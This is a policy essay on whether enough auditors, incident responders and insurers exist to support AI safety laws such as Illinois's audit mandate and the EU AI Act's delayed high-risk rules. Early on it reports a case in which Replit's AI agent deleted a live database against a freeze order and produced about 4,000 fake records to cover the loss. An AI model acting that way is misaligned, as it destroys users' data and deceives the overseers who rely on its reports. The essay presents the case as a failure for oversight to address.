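# Audit, incident response and insurance capacity as preconditions for AI safety mandates

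## What AI safety laws expect outside services to do

AI safety laws place duties, often called mandates, on companies that develop or use artificial intelligence. A company can meet some of these duties by itself, for instance by publishing a safety plan. Others require outside help from an auditor who examines the company, a response team that steps in when a system causes harm, or an insurer that pays for the damage. Lawmakers seldom provide these services and instead leave them to private firms, non-profits and a handful of public bodies, so a company's ability to obey the law depends partly on a market that the law does not control.

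The newest US state laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenues above $500 million. Few companies fit that description. A law on hiring software or medical devices would cover far more, and the number of companies a law covers matters as much as the number of suppliers who can help them comply.

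### The auditor, the responder and the insurer

A real failure shows the role of each service. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Replit's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little or no human supervision) deleted a live database despite orders to freeze all changes. The agent then produced about 4,000 fake records that covered up the loss.

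An auditor does most of its work before such an event. It would check whether the agent had permission to delete live data, whether the company had tested how the agent behaved under a freeze, and whether the company's public claims about its safeguards were true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation measures how a system, or the organisation running it, behaves. An audit can include both, and it ends in a judgement that outsiders can rely on. Many organisations, usually called evaluators, test models without judging the company that made them. Some outside assessors are closer to extra staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, describes assessors who bring specialist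 knowledge or add staff during busy periods of testing. This helps the developer, but it does not satisfy a law that requires an independent check.

A responder's work starts once the harm has begun. In a case like Replit's, someone has to cut off the agent's access, restore the data, separate the fake records from the real ones and work out from the logs what happened. The responder may be the company's own engineers, a specialist firm on contract, or a public computer security incident response team (CSIRT) like those many governments run for their whole country. Incident response is an established trade for cyberattacks but less so for AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up panels of approved AI responders, in addition to the specialists who already handle data breaches and product recalls. Incident reporting is a separate task, which involves notifying an authority that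 a model has caused harm but does not stop the harm.

Within the limits of the policy, an insurer can cover the policyholder's own losses, such as the wiped database, or its legal liability to customers and strangers who sue. It may also charge less to a company that can show better safeguards, and in this way insurance could do some of a regulator's work. In nuclear power, Trout and colleagues write, insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on the findings of engineering safety reports. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that car insurers want accurate safety ratings because they pay for crashes, so they fund the institute that produces the ratings.

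*Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. Even *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026), a think-tank paper that wants insurers to act as safety regulators, concedes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check customers' claims. Lawmakers can count on insurers to pay for covered losses, but it is less certain that insurance will make customers behave more safely, since that depends on how much insurers can see of what customers do.

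### Three ways to depend on a service

Some laws require companies to use an outside service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, according to 2024 work on AI accountability by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier AI developers. An older example is car insurance, where every US state except New Hampshire came to require liability cover. Under such a law, a company that cannot find a supplier is in breach even if its product is safe.

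The pool of suppliers shrinks further when the law also specifies who qualifies. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office that Congress has not passed, defines an assessment as a review by a licensed independent verification organisation, so no assessment could start until the first licence was issued.

A law may reward companies for using an outside service instead of requiring them to use it. Under an early version of California's SB 813, if an approved outside body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped that clause before the bill became law. Under a law like this, a company that cannot find a certifier formally loses only that advantage. In practice, however, customers can make the service a condition of doing business.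 CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they carry insurance, so for many firms an activity that nobody will insure is close to forbidden.

Laws can also depend on outside services without saying so, and this dependence is the easiest to overlook. Illinois gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The two state offices must review developers' reports and may pass them on to other parts of government. Large developers must publish how they respond to incidents, but the Illinois Act's section on reporting does not require anyone to contain the harm. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* describe timely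 reports to the government as essential, which makes most sense if somebody who receives the report can act on it. Liability law also rests on an unstated assumption that whoever loses the lawsuit can pay, and after a large accident the money often comes from an insurer.

These differences affect when people notice a shortage. A shortage of auditors becomes obvious when the law requires audits, because companies have to wait for them and complain. If the law only assumes that a response team exists, people may not notice that it's missing until an accident happens.

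### What capacity consists of

Counting auditors can give a misleading picture of audit capacity, which also depends on their competence. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK alone, but add that few if any hold certification from the country's accreditation service. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession.

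Auditors have difficulty being both independent and competent because the people who know frontier models best tend to work for the companies that build them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told NTIA that this was the case for specialists in adversarial testing. Auditors also depend on the clients who pay them. NTIA warned that demand for people who are both qualified and strictly independent could exceed supply, and that relaxing either requirement might increase the number of auditors but lower the quality of audits.

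Auditors also need access. An expert with no conflicts of interest can still conclude little after seeing only what any user sees, and Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators were in that position at the end of 2025. Their paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The levels range from relying heavily on what the company provides to being able to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so if a law required them, no firm could do the audit. Access is unusual because a legislature can create much of it at once by ordering companies to open their files.

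Auditors also need agreed standards, or two competent firms can examine the same company and reach different conclusions. The problem is partly scientific, because assessors still struggle to design tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was not obvious which standards would be appropriate or effective. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Both statements appear in *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

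Much of this also applies to responders, for whom access matters even more because they need it to stop a system. Insurance is different because its capacity is measured in money, as the total loss that insurers are willing and able to cover. Extra insurers add less capacity if a single event can hit all of them. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so one defect could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers call this a correlated loss, and some have begun to write exclusions, which are clauses that remove AI losses from a policy's coverage.

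### Why one shortage leads to another

The price of an insurance policy shows how far the services rely on each other. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often incidents occur per unit of use, and exposure is how much the customer uses the system. The system factor adjusts for design and safeguards, the sector factor for the line of business, and the accumulation loading for correlated losses.

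Most of these terms depend on information that others produce. Severity estimates come partly from records of past incidents, which responders are well placed to compile, and partly from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how much damage is possible. Insurers would normally estimate probability from years of claims, but the paper argues that AI changes too fast for that and proposes testing how often the current system fails until better data exist. Audits can supply the system factor. Insurers without this information have to guess, and CSIS describes carriers that cannot see which models a customer runs or verify that the customer has the controls it claims.

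Auditors in turn depend on the other services, because they need a standard to audit against and a good standard draws on what has gone wrong before. In anaesthesia, for example, the Closed Claims Project pooled insurers' malpractice claims and used them to develop new safety measures, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to cut deaths sharply and increase the supply of insurance.

Responders need access to the system and logs of what it did. Insurers need the same logs when a claim comes in. A policy may exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, but without logs it is often impossible to tell such a fault from the customer's own setup mistake, so the insurer cannot enforce the exclusion. Companies would keep the right logs if an audit standard or an insurer required them, so the logs that responders and insurers need depend in turn on auditing and insurance.

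Trout and colleagues call this a cold-start problem because the parts work best together, so nobody gains much by building one alone. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would presumably benefit from the coordinated effort the paper recommends. Still, it is hard to deny that the parts depend on each other. A mandate for one service can fail because another is missing, but it can also provide something another service needs. For example, compulsory audits could give insurers the standardised risk data that Brundage and colleagues argue they need before they can offer cover.

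### A queue for certificates

A shortage of auditors can make a legal deadline impossible to meet. Suppose a law requires 400 AI systems to each get a certificate from an outside auditor within two years. If auditors can issue 100 certificates in the first year and their output grows by 50% a year, they will have issued only 250 by the deadline.

| Year | Certificates auditors can issue | Systems certified by year's end | Systems still waiting |
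|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 (deadline) | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 225 | 400 | 0 |

At the deadline, 250 systems have certificates and 150 are still waiting. The queue clears about eight months into the third year. Until then, owners of uncertified systems must withdraw them, or run them unlawfully and hope that the regulator does not enforce the law. The riskiest systems are not necessarily audited first, and auditors may serve whoever pays most.

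The lawmaker can postpone the deadline, as the European Union has done for part of its AI Act. Eight months would be enough here if auditors keep expanding, but they may respond to a delay by not hiring. If they continue to issue 100 certificates a year, they will issue the last one at the end of year four.

Reducing the demand means exempting 150 systems or giving them a later deadline. That carries little risk if the 150 are harmless, but considerable risk if nobody yet knows which ones are.

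Audit capacity would have to grow more than the size of the backlog suggests. To finish on time, auditors would have to issue 160 certificates in the first year or triple their output in the second. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) proposes that government pay for training and research, sponsor prizes, provide data and computing power, and hire its own evaluators. The think tank interface has asked European governments for grants and competitions, and California has created a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. Training people takes time, however, and the example allows only two years.

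The remaining option is to lower the standard. If each audit took three-eighths less work, the same auditors would certify all 400 systems by the deadline. They would probably miss more problems, and the certificate would look the same to the public.

The example makes the mandate easier to meet by assuming that each system needs only one certificate. If certificates instead lapse after a year, auditors spend much of their time on renewals, only 150 systems hold a valid certificate at the deadline, and full coverage comes only in the fifth year.

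People who study this kind of shortage hold roughly four views on what the law should do. Some say lawmakers should impose the mandate first, because suppliers will not invest until customers have to buy. Others say lawmakers should wait until the services exist, because a duty that companies cannot meet leads to paralysis or sham compliance. A third group wants government to build and certify the suppliers itself, since the market may produce too few or the wrong kind. A fourth would pass mandates now, with exceptions and stages, so that the duty grows no faster than the capacity to meet it.

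## The case for mandating first

Supporters of mandating first argue that audit firms won't pay to hire scarce specialists and develop methods for auditing frontier developers unless they expect customers. If lawmakers wait for firms to build this capacity before requiring audits, neither side will act. A law with a fixed date ends the deadlock because some companies will have to buy audits from that date on.

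Suppose a hypothetical audit firm must spend $4 million before it can sign its first audit, and would then earn $10 million if developers buy audits and nothing if they don't. It breaks even when the chance of sales is 40%. If audits are voluntary and the firm puts that chance at 20%, it stays out. If a legal duty raises the chance to 80%, expected earnings are $8 million and the firm enters. But the firm must also expect the duty to last. If it sees a 75% chance that lawmakers will repeal the duty before it takes effect, which would return the chance of sales to 20%, the overall chance of sales is only 35% and the firm stays out.

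Soder and Oueslati (2025) made this argument in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the think tank interface while the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They wanted outside assessment before release to be the default, with a narrow exemption, because this would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. They expected a more mature market to lower prices and to help small developers most, since these depend on outsiders for the cybersecurity experts and social scientists that a large company can hire itself. They also pointed out that few organisations had experience of such work when the EU imposed its yearly audits on online platforms. NTIA adds that, over a longer period, visible demand could persuade students that AI assurance is a real career.

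### Weak demand without a law

The argument fails if companies would buy audits without a mandate. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt, who works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, reports that demand for independent assurance is currently low. Pratt gives four reasons: regulators have not made clear what they expect, companies know little about what assurance offers, they worry about exposing proprietary systems, and they know little about the risks of new AI systems. At a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Of the 76 respondents asked for the most promising remedy, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through incident reporting and registers of AI uses.

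This evidence is fairly weak. The summit drew people who work in assurance, and they would benefit from a law that forces others to buy it. So would the assurance providers who told DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that regulators could help increase demand. Pratt's complaint is also mainly about companies that deploy AI, whereas the new state laws target the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that only a few frontier developers took part in outside assessment, all voluntarily.

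There are good reasons to expect the market to buy too little assurance, though. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* names four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities (benefits to people who don't pay for them), uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. If an audit prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects have no connection to the company that bought it, so the company has too little reason to buy one. A law can correct this in a way that better marketing by auditors cannot. But Frontier Economics estimates that the UK market could reach £6.53 billion a year by 2035 at its recent rate of growth, even if many of the barriers remain. So an assurance market will probably grow without a mandate, although it may not examine frontier developers.

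Brundage and colleagues doubt that customer demand will put pressure on every frontier developer to be audited. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give little priority to selling to businesses or even to releasing products, so they have few customers who could ask for an audit. A legal duty could cover these developers, but the Illinois duty probably would not, since it applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue.

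Weak demand may also be a sensible response to weak supply. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* lists regulation, liability and market expectations as drivers of demand, but also predicts that demand will grow as assurers get better. If companies aren't buying audits because they doubt their quality, a mandate makes them buy without resolving that doubt.

### What Illinois requires

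Illinois put the argument into practice when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires audits only of large frontier developers. Each must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify with the help of subcontractors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.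 The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it handles catastrophic risk. It describes how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models that it uses only internally. The auditor must determine whether the developer wrote, published and followed this document. The same section covers the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risks that go to the state, and whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk are true. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

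The auditor checks whether a company followed its own written framework, not whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe. A company that faithfully followed a lax framework could pass, which limits what the public can learn from the audit. But the narrower task also makes auditors easier to find, because it is close to what accounting firms already do.

Developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers may require auditors to read the material on company premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, which partly addresses concerns about proprietary systems. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and explain the methods used. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and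 carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone gives developers little reason to buy an audit, let alone a good one, so much of their incentive depends on whether they fear the publicity.

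The Act leaves open who may call themselves an auditor. It creates no licence or registry, and no state office has to approve a developer's choice of auditor. Partnership on AI recommends that professional bodies in this field vet applicants, keep public lists of members, handle complaints and expel people who break the rules, but Illinois has set up no such body. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not identify any that deal with frontier models.

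### The time before the first audit

The audit duty begins almost 18 months after the signing. Legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 as they amended the bill. Supporters see the delay as part of the design, since it gives auditors a known starting date and time to prepare. An Ada Lovelace Institute interviewee who worked on the certification of AI auditors proposed a similar approach in 2025, with mandatory yearly audits from 2027, which would leave "a couple of years to build up the ecosystem". The interviewee also expected companies to behave better once they knew that somebody would check their work every year.

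Before the audit duty starts, auditors can recruit, write methods and find partners with the skills they lack. A law-firm briefing republished by Mondaq (2026) suggests that developers run a trial audit during this period so that they can find and fix problems early. Another briefing carried by Mondaq (2026) advises them to start identifying qualified evaluators now. If developers follow this advice, auditors will have paying customers well before 2028.

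The period may be longer than it looks. The Act sets a date from which developers must retain an auditor each year, but no deadline for the first audit report. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

Other states may fill some of the gaps that Illinois left. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia law that requires a state commission to study licensing for AI auditors; a bill could follow in early 2027. It also describes a California law that calls for working groups on standards, alongside the state's auditor registry. This does not show that the Illinois mandate caused the other states to act, but an auditor who meets one state's standards could use the same methods in another.

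The Illinois duty is less attractive to investors because it creates few customers and faces political risk. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, although the second Mondaq briefing cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of clients could be smaller, since one company may own several models. A handful of clients may support some specialist firms, but hardly a whole profession. The political risk arises because the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The Act lets developers comply through federal rules instead if those include equally strict audits, so an auditor would keep its customers in that case. It would lose them if the federal government overrode state law without replacing it.

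### Whether the duty or the profession came first

Supporters also appeal to history. In a Chicago Tribune article republished by The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski ask who will perform the Illinois audits. They do not regard the lack of an AI auditing profession as a flaw in the law, since they believe American industries have often needed independent checks before anyone was ready to supply them. The Malackowskis co-founded AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in who performs the audits.

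One of the Malackowskis' examples is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation now known as UL. Electrical fires were destroying buildings in the 1890s while manufacturers insisted that their products were safe, and in 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test them. Another example is the pair of securities laws that Congress passed in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash. The Malackowskis credit these laws with building a profession around company accounts, with rules on independence, documented methods and a partner who signs the audit. They write that Congress decided who was qualified to examine companies' accounts, rather than judging for itself which companies were sound.

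The UL example does not show a legal duty creating a profession. The laboratory grew out of the insurance business, and in the Malackowskis' account no law required manufacturers to use it. The securities laws are a better example, but accountants had been auditing companies for decades before Congress acted. Brundage and colleagues trace modern financial auditing to the 19th century, when investors were sending large sums across borders, notably to pay for American railways. The Malackowskis summarize the usual sequence as a technology, then a way to measure it, then a profession, and finally a market that trusts the measurement. A mandate imposed before the profession exists would reverse part of that order.

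Seatbelts followed a similar path. An engineer at Volvo designed the three-point belt in 1959, and the company gave up its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that the belt worked. The UK made seatbelts compulsory in new cars in 1965, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recounts. By then lawmakers could require something that already existed and had evidence behind it.

These cases still support the weaker argument that suppliers appear once somebody wants to pay them. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the growth of product-testing laboratories that enough demand can eventually produce qualified assessors. They add that voluntary incentives brought in many manufacturers, but that the rest often joined only when the law required it. In the early cases the demand came from insurers and investors. If private demand for AI audits is as weak as Partnership on AI believes, the law has to create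 the demand instead.

A legal mandate may be a poor substitute for demand from insurers and investors, who lose money if the inspector is wrong. A developer that buys an audit because the law requires it may want only the auditor's signature.

### Cheap signatures

The main objection to mandating first is that the auditors and standards a mandate relies on do not yet exist. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, made this objection to legislators on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association. Bos said the bill required "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards", and that such audits would give an appearance of accountability with no real ability to assess anything. Bos wanted the audit clause removed, or at least delayed until a study had shown that qualified auditors and standards existed or could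 realistically be created.

Bos criticised a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a vague definition of risks to children, but the Act as passed contains neither. The complaint about standards still applies, and people with no stake in defeating the bill share the underlying worry. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, warn that asking the impossible encourages corner-cutting. One commenter told NTIA that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all. AI Frontiers attributes the problem to developers choosing and paying their own auditors. Because there are so few clients, an auditor that loses one for being strict may lose a large part of its income.

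The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that the auditors already exist. He said legislators had looked into it and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, that could do the work. The Malackowskis are less confident. They think accounting firms will struggle to combine frontier expertise with their existing methods, while evaluators know the models but do not normally certify compliance. They also warn that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which they say the Act forbids. The Act prohibits a financial interest but does not mention research ties, so their reading overstates the rule. Because the Act does not define "financial interest", the number of auditors it excludes will depend on how the attorney general and the courts read the term.

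More auditors may not be enough if the good ones refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an audit matters most. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers, and that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Auditors could reasonably turn down the work for those reasons. They propose carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but the Illinois Act does not offer such protection.

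Supporters have a better reply than Didech's. They can argue that audits have to start before they can improve, even if the early ones are weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that compulsory audits create a reason to define what an audit should cover and how to measure the results. The Illinois publication rules could help with this, because if one auditor interviews staff and tests controls while another only reads policies, their published methods should reveal the difference, unless redactions hide it. A critic could then name the firm and the lead auditor who signed. But somebody has to read the reports and act on them, and no Illinois body has the power to disqualify a careless auditor. The first scheduled occasion to propose such a power is 1 January 2029, when the state's emergency management agency must deliver its first yearly report to the legislature, including any changes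 it recommends to the Act.

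## The case for waiting until the services exist

Supporters of waiting think a legal duty should start only once companies can find the services they need to obey it. The Illinois audit duty covers a handful of very large developers, so a shortage of auditors there would affect few companies. The European Union's AI Act also covers the makers of medical devices, lifts, hiring software and face-recognition systems, so a shortage of assessors could keep many useful products from the people who need them.

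Suppose two companies make software that helps doctors read scans. The law requires a certificate from an outside assessor, and every assessor has a two-year queue. The careful company keeps its product off the market while it waits. Its rival starts selling at once, guessing that no regulator will punish a company for lacking a certificate that nobody could have obtained in time. If the guess is right, the law has given a head start in sales to the company that lawmakers most wanted to restrain.

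The regulator has no good options either. It can punish every company without a certificate, which takes working products away from hospitals, or it can ignore the breaches. If it ignores them, companies will expect the same leniency later, when certificates are easy to get and only careless companies lack them.

The usual objection to waiting, that assessors will not appear until a law brings them customers, is less convincing when only public bodies can provide what is missing. Under the AI Act, a testing firm cannot issue a certificate until a national authority has approved the firm, and customers cannot speed up that approval by offering to pay more.

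### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. Sometimes the provider may do the assessment itself, but otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to do these assessments.

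The EU AI Act covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education and border control, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second is AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Article 43 sets the conformity assessment route for each group.

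| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

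The biometric category includes systems that identify people at a distance, read their emotions or sort them by physical traits. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Under the Act, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use (Zenner, 2024).

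Harmonised standards are European technical standards that spell out how to meet a legal requirement. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Providers of biometric systems that apply these standards can also avoid using a notified body. When standards are late, biometric companies have to use notified bodies that they might not otherwise have needed. Each assessment also takes more work if the assessor has no agreed standard to check against.

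Some makers of regulated products are in a similar position. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside "notified body" if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's technical requirements, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Lawmakers confirmed in the same amendment that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Until the standards or common specifications exist, however, many manufacturers cannot use the option to skip outside assessment.

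By October 2026 most of the standards were about a year and a half late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October. The others were still in development that month.

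The finished standard describes how a provider should manage quality across its organisation. The exemption for biometric systems depends on standards for the technical requirements, so this one does not free biometric companies from using a notified body.

### How the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). After consulting companies and governments, it reported delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of standards and guidance. It warned that these gaps could significantly raise the cost of compliance.

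The Commission wanted to tie the start date to readiness. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the rules would have applied to listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and to regulated products twelve months after. If the confirmation came late or never came, the rules would still have applied to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

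The Commission had named the delay in designating assessment bodies as one of the obstacles, but its test concerned standards and support tools. The Commission could therefore have confirmed readiness when hardly any notified bodies existed.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both replaced the readiness test with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reported during the negotiations. Parliament approved the final law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The rules now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. These were the latest dates possible under the Commission's proposal, so the final law makes the maximum delay certain.

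They also reduced the number of systems that need assessment under the Act. AI in machinery will now fall mainly under the EU's machinery law, with equivalent safety requirements due by August 2028. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### A readiness test or a fixed date

A readiness test gives a lot of power to whoever decides that it has been met. Under the proposal, the Commission would have made that decision, and because it writes much of the guidance, it would have been judging its own work as well as that of others. It missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* recounts.

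Standards bodies would also have had some influence over the date. Industry experts usually sit on the committees that write technical standards, and their employers may benefit if the work goes slowly. This doesn't mean that anyone stalled the AI standards on purpose. But outsiders can notice stalling only if they can see how the committees work, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

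Companies would also have found it harder to plan. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 March 2027, a company selling hiring software would have had to comply by 1 September. Without a confirmation by 2 June, the December date would have applied. A cautious company would have had to prepare for the earliest plausible date, while a competitor could have risked planning for the latest. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland told other governments that it preferred fixed, predictable extensions because they gave everyone legal certainty. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for the two dates that lawmakers later adopted.

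SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date to depend on standards and official guidance, because small firms need something they can follow. Two telecoms associations asked for the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. If such a rule set no latest start date, no company would ever have to comply without a standard to work from, but a dispute over a single standard could suspend the law for years. The companies that found the law most burdensome would have the least reason to settle that dispute.

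A fixed date avoids that problem, but it arrives whether or not anyone is ready. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new dates do not depend on standards. Companies may still suspect that lawmakers will move the dates again. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for listed uses. Companies that took that deadline seriously had already spent money on compliance, while those that ignored it got 16 more months. Supporters of waiting worry that companies learn not to take the law seriously when it imposes impossible duties, but a last-minute postponement can have the same effect.

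### Approving the assessors

Each EU country needs a notifying authority to examine would-be assessors, designate those that qualify and then monitor them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). The rules for this work applied from 2 August 2025, but Zenner had noted a year earlier that the Act set no concrete time frame for carrying it out. Companies could therefore reach their deadline for obtaining certificates before the authorities had approved anyone to issue them.

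To speed up designation, the amended Act lets an organisation that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the medical-device rules, submit one application and have one combined assessment. Notified bodies that already work under a product law can use the same procedure to add AI. A body designated under several product laws needs only one AI designation for all of them. The combined procedure is available only where the product law provides for it.

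The final text also temporarily lets existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI in the products they already cover. This applies only if the authorities checked certain conditions, including independence and competence, when approving them under the product law. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

A body that applied on the day of that deadline would have only about six months to obtain its designation before the rules for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. It is also unclear whether the body could keep working in the meantime. Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the temporary power. The law's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, describe the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, about six months before manufacturers need it most.

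A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI system covered by its designation, which the European Union defines with a list of codes. Some codes refer to a product law or a type of biometric system, and others to a technology such as image recognition, generative AI or AI agents. A country could therefore have several notified bodies but none that can assess, for example, a medical device built on generative AI.

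The EU's AI Office will add to the demand for assessors. It is responsible for the outside assessment of some high-risk systems, including certain systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must pass these assessments on to notified bodies, so they will require the same assessors as everyone else's systems.

*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of notified bodies and the work that each may do. The number of bodies designated under the Act by late 2026 is uncertain but was probably very small. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) that it was the first body accredited for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which recognises DEKRA's competence, but an assessor also needs a designation from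 a national authority to issue certificates under the Act. Biometric Update reported that the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a pilot biometric assessment service in October while it was still seeking designation. Until BSI obtains it, customers can use the service only to prepare.

These two cases give some support to mandating first. DEKRA obtained its accreditation five months before the original deadline, when it could expect customers soon. The postponement gave those customers another 16 months before they had to buy anything. However, BSI launched its pilot after the postponement, so the later deadline did not deter every assessor. BSI lacked official approval, which an earlier deadline for its customers would not have supplied.

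### Team-NB's warning

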